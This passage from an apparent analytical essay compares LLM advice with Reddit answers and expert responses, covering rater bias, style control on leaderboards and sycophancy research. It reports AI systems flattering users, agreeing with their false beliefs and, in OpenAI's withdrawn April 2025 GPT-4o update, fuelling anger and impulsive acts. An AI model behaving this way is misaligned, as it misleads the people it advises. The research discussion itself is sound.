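Because the statement compares pleasing with guidance, a rater could agree with it either because a reply was very warm or because its guidance was thin. It also doesn't distinguish flattery from endorsement. That difference matters on r/getdisciplined because people post there when they are unhappy with their own behaviour, so agreeing with them often means agreeing that they should change. GPT-4o's reply to the 31-year-old contains encouragement and mild praise, but it doesn't approve of anything he did wrong. Sycophancy on this subreddit is more likely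 to mean going easy on people, for example by telling a man who has skipped the gym for a month that rest is important too.

A more detailed questionnaire gives some idea of how readers treat each kind of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) showed 877 people conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. In two of their studies, with 586 of these people, the chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers rated the flattering chatbot as much more sycophantic, by an average of 2.32 standard deviations in one study and 1.57 in the other.

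Their answers fell into three groups, which had different relationships with the rated quality of the chatbot's information:

| What readers noticed | Example statement | Correlation with rated quality of information (two studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | "Appeared eager to please A." | −.27 and −.33 |
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint." | −.08 and 0 |
| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation." | +.26 and +.26 |

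Obsequiousness is the closest match to the statement about pleasing, and readers who noticed it tended to rate the information lower. This makes it more likely that Kumar and colleagues' raters also counted it as a fault and preferred GPT-4o for its other qualities. But even the largest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rated quality.

The figures for uncritical agreement are more worrying. Readers noticed when a chatbot never questioned the user, but they didn't think its information was any worse. A panel like this would mark a reply down for gushing, but might not do so for telling someone that a bad plan was fine.

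### Readers whom nobody flatters

Most of the people in Rehani and colleagues' studies and in Kumar and colleagues' had no personal stake in the advice, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants either had one or imagined that they did. People enjoy being told that they are right but get little pleasure from reading that a stranger is. Expert raters may therefore not give flattering advice the higher marks that flattered users give it, and they might even find the flattery embarrassing. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that people who watch one person flatter another may ridicule it, whereas a chatbot usually flatters its user in private. A panel of raters sees the chatbot's flattery from the outside, as those onlookers do.

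This is a good reason to doubt that the raters on r/getdisciplined rewarded endorsement, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they rewarded warmth, because readers clearly value warmth towards other people. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people across four experiments read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the reply that better addressed the experience.

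In the first experiment, GPT-4's replies scored 4.08 for compassion, against 3.50 for replies from the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers. In the third, GPT-4 scored 4.08 and volunteers at a crisis helpline scored 3.47. Readers chose GPT-4's reply over the helpline volunteer's 74 per cent of the time when they didn't know the source and 62 per cent of the time when they did. GPT-4's lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones, and most people asking for advice are describing a problem.

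The last experiment divided responsiveness into understanding, validation and caring. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, most of all on caring (3.24 against 2.69), which covers expressions of empathy, concern and support. Its lead on validation was smaller (3.54 against 3.24). These readers seem to have responded more to expressed concern than to agreement.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the helpline volunteers, who are trained for telephone calls. The experiments also tested compassion, and the people in the accounts hadn't asked for advice, so the warmer reply deserved the higher mark. The results show that readers notice and like warmth towards a stranger, but not that they mistake it for good advice.

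Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that people might react differently to replies addressed to themselves. They cite an earlier experiment in which recipients also found AI replies more emotionally supportive than human ones, although the advantage disappeared when recipients believed an AI had written the replies. Warmth therefore seems to appeal both to recipients and to people reading replies addressed to others, at least when the author is hidden.

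Studies 2a and 2b suggest that even endorsement can appeal to someone who isn't really involved. Participants only imagined themselves as the poster, yet sycophancy raised their ratings of quality by 0.64 and 0.90 points, more than the 0.46 points among people with real conflicts. The raters on r/getdisciplined weren't told to imagine themselves as the poster, but some probably did, since they had to say whether they would take a problem of their own to the same commenter.

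### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, describes the episode, in which the company had to choose between relying on users' approval or its own testers' suspicions.

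OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version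 the next day.

OpenAI published no figures for the user tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. But the company had strong commercial reasons to trust its users' approval, and still concluded that it had been misleading. The case also supports using experienced judges. The testers spent a lot of time with each new model, whereas a rater who sees one reply to one post can't notice that a model praises everybody.

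Kumar and colleagues generated their replies in August 2025, more than three months after the withdrawal, so their results don't describe the withdrawn version.

### Training a model to be warm

The experiments on readers treat tone and content as separate. A writer can vary one without the other, but training a model to change its tone may also change its content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with known answers.

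The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general trivia. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the average gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm versions were also about 40 per cent more likely to agree with a user's false belief, such as that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Except for the smallest model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't damaged their general abilities. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Three of the models were also trained the same way on cold, concise replies, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The cold replies may have differed from the warm ones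 in more than warmth, but this result suggests that the training process itself probably wasn't the cause.

Models may have learned to soften the truth when they are being warm because people often do this in the text the models are trained on. Another possible cause is that the people who rate models' replies during training reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. If so, the preference for warm replies not only distorts the comparison with Reddit but also helps make models less willing to contradict their users.

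This doesn't mean that warm advice from an LLM is usually wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy, and they mostly tested factual questions and have only early evidence on personal advice. Part of the warmth in Kumar and colleagues' replies came from instructions, and when Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions instead of training, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The posts on r/getdisciplined also contain few factual claims for a model to get wrong. A similar loss of accuracy would matter more if the 31-year-old had said he was sad and then asked whether he could safely stop taking his medication.

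## Separating style from substance

GPT-4o's reply to the 31-year-old differs from the fitness-instructor answer in both style and advice, so raters could have preferred it for either reason. Researchers can adjust the win rate for differences in style, compare only replies with similar styles, or rewrite the replies so that the same advice appears in more than one style. Only rewriting, which is an experiment, can show which features make a reply win, because the first two methods rely on choices raters have already made and can only show which features tend to go with winning.

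### Adjusting the win rate

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the gap between their strengths, a − b. Adjustment adds a term for style:

log-odds(A beats B) = (a − b) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The style measure could be length, and γ is how much each unit of it helps a reply win. A regression estimates the strengths and γ together from all the raters' choices. The gap a − b then estimates how A would do against B if they were equal in style.

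Suppose GPT-4o beats the top-voted answer 75 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of 1.10. If the difference in style accounts for 0.70 of that, the remaining 0.40 corresponds to a win rate of 60 per cent. GPT-4o's lead over an even split would shrink from 25 points to 10.

The regression can estimate γ only if style varies separately from authorship. Length probably does. In the 25 posts with reported word counts, the top-voted answers averaged 113 words, with a standard deviation of 106, so some were probably longer than GPT-4o's replies. Praise may be too closely tied to authorship, though. If GPT-4o praises nearly every poster and Reddit commenters hardly ever do, a regression can't separate the effect of the praise on raters from the effect of the advice that comes with it.

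### Arena's style control

The best-known adjustment of this kind is style control on LMArena, a voting site now called Arena. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced it in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang developed the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adding four features to the Bradley-Terry model: a reply's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two replies, so a 20-word gap counts far more between replies of 40 and 20 words than between replies of 520 and 500. On this measure, which can't exceed 1, the 22-word fitness-instructor answer and GPT-4o's reply of roughly 245 words are 0.84 apart.

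Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone, using an LLM to label each reply's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. But controlling for length and formatting reduced the regression's estimate of the gap between those two tones by about two-fifths, probably because positive replies tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. The coefficient for length was more than five times as large as any other.

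Style control is still in use. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with style features, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one exception: in August 2025 the web search leaderboard went back to the ordinary model by default because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the reply on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

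Style helps predict which answer people prefer, so these adjustments have a real pattern to correct for. In *chatbot arena analysis*, a blogger tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena contests from 11 surface features, such as word count and number of bullet points, without using the meaning of the text. The predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When extra words carry extra advice

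Correcting for position is safe because a reply's position on the page doesn't affect the quality of its advice. Correcting for length is riskier because a reply can be longer by giving more useful advice. Suppose that raters care only about the number of useful suggestions in a reply, that each suggestion takes 40 words, and that GPT-4o makes five while the Reddit commenter makes one. A regression that includes length will attribute GPT-4o's whole lead to length and estimate that the two sources would be equal if they wrote the same amount. That would be misleading, since the raters didn't care about length, and adjusting for it also removed the effect of the extra suggestions.

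Li and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for style can also remove real differences in quality, a problem called over-control. They note that a model that explains its reasoning step by step may give answers that are both longer and more often right. They call their analysis observational and want to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

An adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of style. A regression that controls only for length and bold type counts any votes won by a confident tone or a clear order of ideas as votes for substance. The 60 per cent in the example could therefore be too low or too high, and the regression can't show which.

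The adjusted figure estimates only how GPT-4o would do if it wrote no more than a Reddit commenter. That might interest someone who wants short advice. But the 31-year-old would get GPT-4o's actual reply, including any useful advice in its extra words.

### Comparing like with like

Matching means keeping only the contests in which both replies have a similar length and layout, then recalculating the win rate. This avoids some of the regression's assumptions, such as that γ is the same for short and long replies. Anyone could do this for r/getdisciplined with the released data.

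The fitness-instructor answer would drop out, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have written anything so short. The models' answers would then probably be compared with better Reddit answers than before, because someone who writes 190 words to a stranger has probably taken more trouble than someone who writes 22. If the models' lead shrank, the researcher couldn't tell whether raters had been rewarding length or whether the long Reddit answers were better.

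Researchers can instead match length in advance by telling the models to write as much as people do. This keeps all the human answers in the comparison, though a model with less space may leave out good suggestions. A recent comparison between LLMs and law professors did this.

### Sixteen law professors

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, ten of each of four kinds:

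- what a particular case or statute says
- what a legal doctrine means
- how the law applies to an invented situation
- why the law is the way it is

Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had submitted, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, each answered all 40 questions. The researchers told both to avoid bullet points and write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. The 50-to-108 range covered the middle half of the professors' sample answers by length. The researchers also standardised the formatting, but left in phrases such as "great question" because the professors had used them too.

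The professors judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and never saw their own answers. They chose the answer they would rather give to a student, and ties were not allowed. The LLMs' answers beat the professors' 75.33 per cent of the time on average (75.92 for Gemini and 74.75 for NotebookLM). Every judge preferred the LLMs' answers overall, though one did so only 56 per cent of the time. Individual professors' answers beat the LLMs' between 3 and 51 per cent of the time. The LLMs' lead was similar for all four kinds of question, with Gemini winning between 74 and 77 per cent of the time.

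Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. The average harm rate was 3.53 per cent for the LLMs' answers and 12.06 per cent for the professors'. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1 per cent, which was lower than either LLM's, to almost 40 per cent. These flags are probably the study's best evidence that the LLMs' answers were better in substance. A contracts professor can recognise a misstatement of contract law, whereas the raters on r/getdisciplined had no comparable way to recognise a plan that would fail. But a judge who already disliked an answer may have been quicker to flag it.

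Salinas and colleagues also measured how often two professors chose the same answer when shown the same pair, one written by Gemini and one by a professor. The two agreed about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions, 68 per cent on cases and statutes, and 65 per cent on doctrine and invented situations. The researchers compare these figures with the lowest agreement that the votes on each pair allow, and treat the excess as a sign of a shared professional standard. However, they calculate that minimum from the same votes, so agreement could never have fallen below it. For example, if four of five professors choose Gemini, the actual agreement and the minimum are both 60 per cent.

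Chance is a better benchmark for the judges' agreement. Two judges who each picked Gemini at random 76 per cent of the time would agree about 63 per cent of the time. By that standard, the professors clearly shared a view of particular answers on policy questions, but barely did on doctrine and invented situations. Judges also chose a professor's answer over an LLM's more often when their colleagues had rated it highly, which is some further evidence of a common standard.

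Only 16 of the 60 professors who had used the casebook took part in the study, and professors from the top 14 law schools were over-represented. The professors also seem to be co-authors of the paper, since its author list includes exactly 16 law professors from 14 schools. They judged which answer they would give to a student, but nobody tested whether students learned more from the answers they chose.

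### What the text features explained

To test whether style explained the result, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer that a program can detect from its words and punctuation. They used the differences between paired answers to predict which one would win. Only length clearly predicted winning. They estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other, and otherwise equal, would win about 65 per cent of the time. Longer answers therefore still had an advantage, even though the instructions on length had narrowed the range of lengths.

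Answers that scored higher on "pedagogical support" or "clarity" tended to lose. The pedagogical support score counted question marks and phrases that guide a learner, and the clarity score came from a formula that favours short words and sentences. Professors probably preferred answers with lower clarity scores because a precise answer about contracts needs terms such as "promissory estoppel", which the formula penalises. Structure, confident tone, nuance and references to legal authority made no significant difference.

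The features explained only part of the LLMs' lead, even though the analysis was fairly generous to style. Salinas and colleagues sorted the contests by the LLM's chance of winning, as predicted from the features, and the LLMs won more often than predicted across the whole range. The gap was largest in the tenth of contests where the features favoured them least. The analysis was generous to style because the regression had no term for who wrote the answer. If the LLMs' answers were both longer and better, the regression could have attributed some of the effect of their quality to length.

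Salinas and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining lead comes from the content of the answers. They are probably right, but features like these can't settle it. The remaining lead shows only that the seven measured features don't fully explain the preference. One of the 40 questions is whether an offer expires when the other person makes a counteroffer. The answers "the offer ends" and "the offer survives" have the same length, the same tone and nearly the same readability, but only the first states the usual rule. The features can't detect that difference, so a preference for the correct answer would be part of the unexplained lead. So would a preference for any element of style that the features miss, such as a clear order of ideas.

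### Rewriting with the content held fixed

A rewriting experiment tests the effect of style directly, by having raters compare polished and plain versions of the same advice. If they prefer the polished version and nothing else has changed, the polish must be the cause. But it is difficult to polish advice without changing anything else.

Researchers studying LLM judges have tried to separate style from substance by having an LLM rewrite answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) instructs the LLM to change an answer's style but never its core meaning, and to leave factual errors alone. One version of the instructions tells it to use as few different words as possible. Another asks for a concise answer with "helpful tips" removed, which would remove the advice from a post on r/getdisciplined.

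*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether LLM judges still favoured their own answers after those answers were restyled with little change of meaning. A humorous style reduced the measured bias from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent for a large model and from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent for a smaller one. Style therefore seems to cause some of the bias. The rest may come from content, or from traces of style that the rewriting left behind. LLM judges may also react to style differently from people.

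The closest test with human raters, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), had people compare scientific texts with versions that an LLM had tried to improve. They tended to find the LLM's versions clearer and more exciting, by a moderate margin. But they preferred the original for a substantial share of the texts and had no clear preference for many others. They were divided about which versions seemed more trustworthy and authentic. Polish alone evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will prefer a text, at least when the original writer is a scientist, though a carelessly written Reddit comment has more to gain from it.

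Cheng and colleagues tested advice with every combination of warm or neutral tone and endorsement or criticism, and found that tone had no significant effect on rated quality. Nobody seems to have done the same with forum answers by rewriting each one in a different style, keeping its recommendations fixed, and asking people to judge the result.

### Reddit comments after editing

The second study by Kumar and colleagues partly separates style from substance. They took the top-voted answer and GPT-4o's reply to 25 of the original posts and had GPT-5 edit each in two ways. One edit added what GPT-5 found missing, and the other applied changes that raters in the first study had asked for. Forty-nine new raters, with the same kinds of job as the first group, each ranked the four edited replies to each of two posts.

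| Edited reply | Average length | Place for overall effectiveness | Place for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted answer, edited by GPT-5 alone | 316.6 words | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-4o's reply, edited by GPT-5 alone | Not reported | 2nd | 1st |
| GPT-4o's reply, edited with raters' feedback | Not reported | 3rd | 2nd |
| Top-voted answer, edited with raters' feedback | 119.8 words | 4th | 4th |

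Length alone probably doesn't explain the rankings. When raters ranked the texts for overall effectiveness, the human answers that GPT-5 had expanded to nearly three times their original length came first, and those it had barely lengthened came last. When they ranked the same texts for long-term benefit, the longest human answers fell to third. A pure preference for length would have produced the same order both times.

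These results are tentative because 49 raters produced only 98 rankings for each question. If raters ranked at random, the gap between two kinds of reply would often be 6 percentage points and occasionally 12. Kumar and colleagues report no statistical test of the change in order. They also left the unedited replies out of this study, so it can't show how much the editing helped.

GPT-5's edits changed much more than the style. Its instructions for editing alone were to keep a comment's original voice and length but add the two to four most important things it lacked, such as empathy, a small first step, a way to handle setbacks or a safety warning. The fitness-instructor answer kept its lower-case opening and its "ppl", but gained suggestions to email one gym and coach a friend for free, advice on cheap certificates, a ten-minute walk for bad days, a weekly progress check and a crisis line.

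That is almost the reverse of a restyling experiment, because the voice stayed scruffy while the amount of advice grew. The version that followed raters' feedback had proper capitals, a sympathetic opening and a suggestion to see a therapist, but far fewer practical steps. If these examples are typical, raters ranked fuller advice in an untidy style first for overall effectiveness and tidier writing with less advice last. This suggests that substance, or at least the appearance of thoroughness, mattered more to them than grammar, though it doesn't show that the additional steps were good ones.

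Another example shows how easily an editor can change the meaning. A 22-year-old asks how anyone finds time for everything, and the top-voted answer recommends a slow cooker and a rice cooker. The commenter admits they have no idea how people do so many things. GPT-5 cut that admission and wrote "What helps me", followed by its own ideas, including two priorities for the season and five minutes of piano scales after dinner. A rater would take these for the commenter's own experience, which could make them more persuasive.

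### GPT-5 on a low setting

Style may also help explain why GPT-4o got slightly higher ratings than GPT-5 in the first study. Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its "verbosity" setting on low, which is meant to shorten answers, and list no such setting for GPT-4o. If GPT-5's replies were shorter, raters may have marked them down for being short or for leaving out useful detail. The comparison would then be weak evidence about whether the newer model gives worse advice.

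But GPT-5 was also set to low verbosity when it edited the human answers to an average of 316.6 words, so that setting evidently didn't keep it brief when its instructions gave it a lot to add. Kumar and colleagues don't report the average length of GPT-5's own replies, though anyone could calculate it from the released data. Running GPT-5 again on a higher verbosity setting, with the same posts and instructions, would be a more direct test.

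### A two-by-two test for forum advice

A proper test would cross two sources of advice with two styles. For each post, an editor would list the recommendations in the top-voted answer and in GPT-4o's reply, along with any reasons given for them. The editor would then write up each list twice, once as a plain Reddit comment and once as a polished reply with headings and encouragement. That makes four versions:

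- Reddit's advice in a plain style
- Reddit's advice in a polished style
- GPT-4o's advice in a plain style
- GPT-4o's advice in a polished style

All four versions would be rewrites, so none would benefit from being an original. People who didn't know the purpose of the study would list the recommendations in each version. If the lists for the plain and polished versions differed, the editor would have to try again. The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as content. Reasons for a recommendation probably should, because they help people judge it. The polished version could be longer, but only through greetings, headings and praise.

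Suppose GPT-4o's polished advice beats Reddit's plain advice 75 per cent of the time. The table shows the win rates each hypothesis predicts for three other contests. The last row uses the earlier example, in which style contributes 0.70 to the log-odds and substance contributes 0.40.

| What raters respond to | Reddit polished beats Reddit plain | GPT-4o plain beats Reddit plain | Reddit polished beats GPT-4o plain |
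|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Substance only | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Both | 67% | 60% | 57% |

The last contest distinguishes most clearly between the hypotheses because it sets one source's style against the other's substance. About 200 independent comparisons would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 60 per cent win rate from an even split, but more would be needed if results varied a lot between posts.

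The effect of polish might depend on the advice it is applied to. Headings can do little for a single sentence about becoming a fitness instructor, but they might make five suggestions much easier to follow. Raters would then prefer the polished version more often when both versions contained GPT-4o's advice than when both contained Reddit's. The opposite could happen if polish made raters more forgiving of thin advice but mattered less to them when the advice was full. Asking raters to also rank the versions for long-term benefit could show whether thinking about the following months makes people care less about polish.

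## The forum answer as a standard, and hidden authorship

Even if style were perfectly separated from advice, GPT-4o would still have been compared with only one kind of human answer, the top-voted one. Premise 3 is that this comparison was fair. Whether it was depends on what kind of answer gets the most votes, how similar the two sides' tasks were, and whether raters could tell which replies came from a machine.

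### What votes measure

Reddit readers can vote on a reply with one click, without having tried the advice or even had the problem. They can also see the reply's position in the thread, and usually its score, so early votes may influence later ones.

In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral tested whether early ratings influence later ones by adding their own ratings to comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They picked the comments at random because, as Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), a comment with high early ratings may simply be a good one. According to MIT News, the news service of Aral's university, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. A comment the researchers rated favourably was 32 per cent more likely to get a favourable rating from its next viewer, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Unfavourable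 ratings made no lasting difference on average, because some readers followed them and others voted to correct them.

An experiment with about 96,000 Reddit comments gave a different result. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found that one extra upvote did not clearly raise a comment's average final score, but one downvote cut it by 37 per cent. These averages are unstable because a few comments had enormous scores. Still, one early downvote may permanently lower a good reply's score.

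Effects of this size would change which comment comes top mainly when scores are close. A 25 per cent lift raises a comment from 40 points to 50, which puts it ahead of one with 45 points but not one with 100.

Position on the page matters too. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, studied votes in 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that puts the highest-scoring answers first. Two of the best predictors of a vote were an answer's height on the page and its share of the page's words. Both mattered more when a question had more answers. Readability and the writer's reputation hardly mattered. Voters favoured answers that were long compared with the others on the page, rather than long answers in general, which suggests that they voted for what caught their eye.

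Good answers may also be fuller and rise to the top, so these records can't separate bias from merit. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*. They showed Mechanical Turk workers real answers to questions about English in random order and asked them to choose the most correct one. Some workers also saw invented scores, with the answers sorted by score. When these workers had eight answers to choose from, they picked one from the top half of the page 68 per cent of the time, although its placement was random. The text also affected their choices. When the researchers averaged over position, the answers chosen most often with invented scores were mostly the same ones chosen most often without them (a correlation of 0.80 for eight answers).

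A top-voted answer is therefore probably one of the better replies in its thread, but not reliably the best. Even the best reply may fall well short of the best advice a person could give. Kumar and colleagues' raters preferred the top-voted answers to the 90th-percentile comments. The raters may have seen the same merit in them as Reddit's voters, or shared the voters' taste for fuller replies. A shared taste would have helped the human answers, because the voters would have chosen comments that suited the raters.

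### When the forum and the model disagree

Most people would agree on roughly what a poster on r/getdisciplined should achieve, but relationship advice from a forum and from a model can differ on the goal itself. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared replies from four inexpensive models with top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice. It counted words such as "leave" and "break up", and words such as "stay" and "communicate". The first group made up 58% of the combined count in the Reddit comments and between 20% and 40% in the models' replies.

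The gap was wider on the 153 posts where Reddit's users agreed most, with at least 70 per cent of the comments van Nuenen counted using the language of leaving. On those posts, the share was 0.87 for the top comments and 0.34 to 0.57 for the models. In one post, a woman writes that her husband monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter calls this controlling behaviour and tells her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano calls her frustration understandable and suggests an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

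Word counts are a crude measure, since "don't leave him" would count as advice to leave. But two people compared 50 pairs of replies, and in all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which reply leaned more towards leaving. Larger models might be more direct.

Van Nuenen uses the forum as a baseline for measuring differences and doesn't treat its advice as correct. The commenters had heard only one side and assumed the woman could afford to leave. GPT-4.1-nano's reply was based on the assumptions that the marriage would continue and that talking to her husband was a sensible next step. If the commenters are right about him, that kind and orderly reply could be dangerous. Two experienced counsellors might disagree about which risk is worse, and a panel's win rate would then depend on which view more of its members held.

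A model's instructions also change its advice. When van Nuenen asked the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the subreddit would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38 per cent, though the models validated feelings instead of telling people they were free to act even more often. Kumar and colleagues also told their models to write like Reddit commenters, so the replies in their study may be closer to the forum's advice than a chatbot's usual answers.

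Even "top-voted" can mean different things. Van Nuenen used only comments of at least 200 characters. The fitness-instructor answer has 115 characters, so his rule would have excluded it, perhaps in favor of a fuller reply.

### An unequal contest

Several differences between the two sides on r/getdisciplined favoured the models:

- Kumar and colleagues told the models to act as an "empathetic, knowledgeable mentor" and give supportive advice tailored to the person. Raters then scored every reply for being supportive and tailored. The commenters had no such instructions.
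- The models produced a full reply to every post, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high, while the unpaid commenters often wrote very little.
- The top-voted answer stood alone, without the rest of its thread to fill the gaps.

Other differences favoured the commenters. The top-voted answer was selected from all the answers in a thread, whereas each model had one attempt at each post and had to be succinct.

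Whether the comparison was fair depends on what it is meant to answer. The 31-year-old wants to know where to take his problem tonight. For him, a chatbot's consistently thorough replies are a real advantage, and there is no reason to correct for it. But the study doesn't exactly match his choice, because he would get a whole thread from Reddit and would use a chatbot without the researchers' mentor instructions. Someone who wants to know whether LLMs *can* advise better than people needs a different comparison, in which the human adviser has enough time, knows what the reply is for and has some reason to try hard.

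### Better human answers

Doctors' answers are a step up from anonymous comments. On r/AskDocs, a subreddit for medical questions, moderators check the credentials of people who answer as physicians. In a widely noticed 2023 study, John Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' answers there with ChatGPT's. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211, an imbalance much like the one on r/getdisciplined.

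In spring 2025, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues asked 52 physicians to rank highly rated r/AskDocs answers against replies from GPT-4 and Meta AI (*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*). The replies were unlabeled, but the invitation had said that the study compared physicians with AI. More than half the raters had less than five years' experience, and the researchers did not measure how much the raters agreed with one another.

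Two other studies used human answers written for publication. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, took 263 questions and answers from a Chinese book on inflammatory bowel disease. Eight specialists had compiled most of the book, with help from 55 other practitioners and five patients. It had gone through nine printings. Three doctors and three patients compared the book's answers with ChatGPT's.

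At the Wharton business school, Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke used 20 answers by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". They gave GPT-4 an example of his writing so that the styles would match. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that 18 experts in ethics, including pastors, a rabbi and academics, found GPT-4's answers and Appiah's equally useful. The table uses the result for the group labelled "random participants".

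| Human answers | Raters | Share of comparisons the LLM won |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians on r/AskDocs (Ayers and colleagues) | Health professionals | 79% |
| Physicians on r/AskDocs (Brooks and colleagues) | Physicians | 79% (GPT-4) |
| Law professors with about three minutes per answer (Salinas and colleagues) | Law professors | 75% |
| Newspaper ethics columnist (Knowledge at Wharton) | "Random participants" | 60% |
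| Specialists' published book (Yan and colleagues) | Doctors and patients | 48% |

Expertise alone doesn't explain these differences, because the physicians on r/AskDocs and the law professors were experts too. The LLMs' lead was large where experts answered quickly and small or absent where they had written for print. Ayers and Yan both tested versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, so nearly the same model was preferred in about four out of five comparisons with one set of doctors and did about as well as another set.

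The pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differ in subject, language and raters. The three doctors who judged the bowel-disease answers co-wrote the paper and may have recognised text from the book, whereas the patients were required not to have read it. A newer model might do much better than the book.

In Yan and colleagues' study, raters found ChatGPT's answers more complete (4.21 out of 5 against 3.88), but the doctors among them thought the book's answers somewhat more accurate. ChatGPT did clearly worse on the 20 questions that doctors and experienced patients had answered together. Many Reddit commenters have the same kind of first-hand experience as those patients, but without a doctor to check what they write.

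### Strangers on skin, oncologists on cancer

That missing check matters most on technical subjects. In *Comparing the Quality of Patient Guidance on Dermatologic Care*, Aflatooni, Bair and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with the most upvoted Reddit comments on 20 questions about eczema, acne and other skin conditions. A dermatologist and a trainee rated ChatGPT 4.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the Reddit comments 2.60. The gap in safety ratings was just as wide. Ratings for how specific the advice was did not differ significantly (4.25 for ChatGPT and 3.80 for Reddit).

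One person asked about severe eczema on the upper lip. The top commenter recommended petroleum jelly and explained how to use it overnight, covered with a tissue that has more jelly on it so that it wouldn't rub off. ChatGPT listed petroleum jelly third among seven suggestions and explained it less well, but added that a dermatologist could prescribe something stronger, which covers the case in which the jelly fails.

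Both raters co-wrote the paper, which doesn't mention hiding the source of the answers from them. They also agreed poorly about the Reddit comments, scoring only 0.20 for accuracy after correction for chance. The two-point gap is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, and it shows that votes guarantee little when voters can't check the facts.

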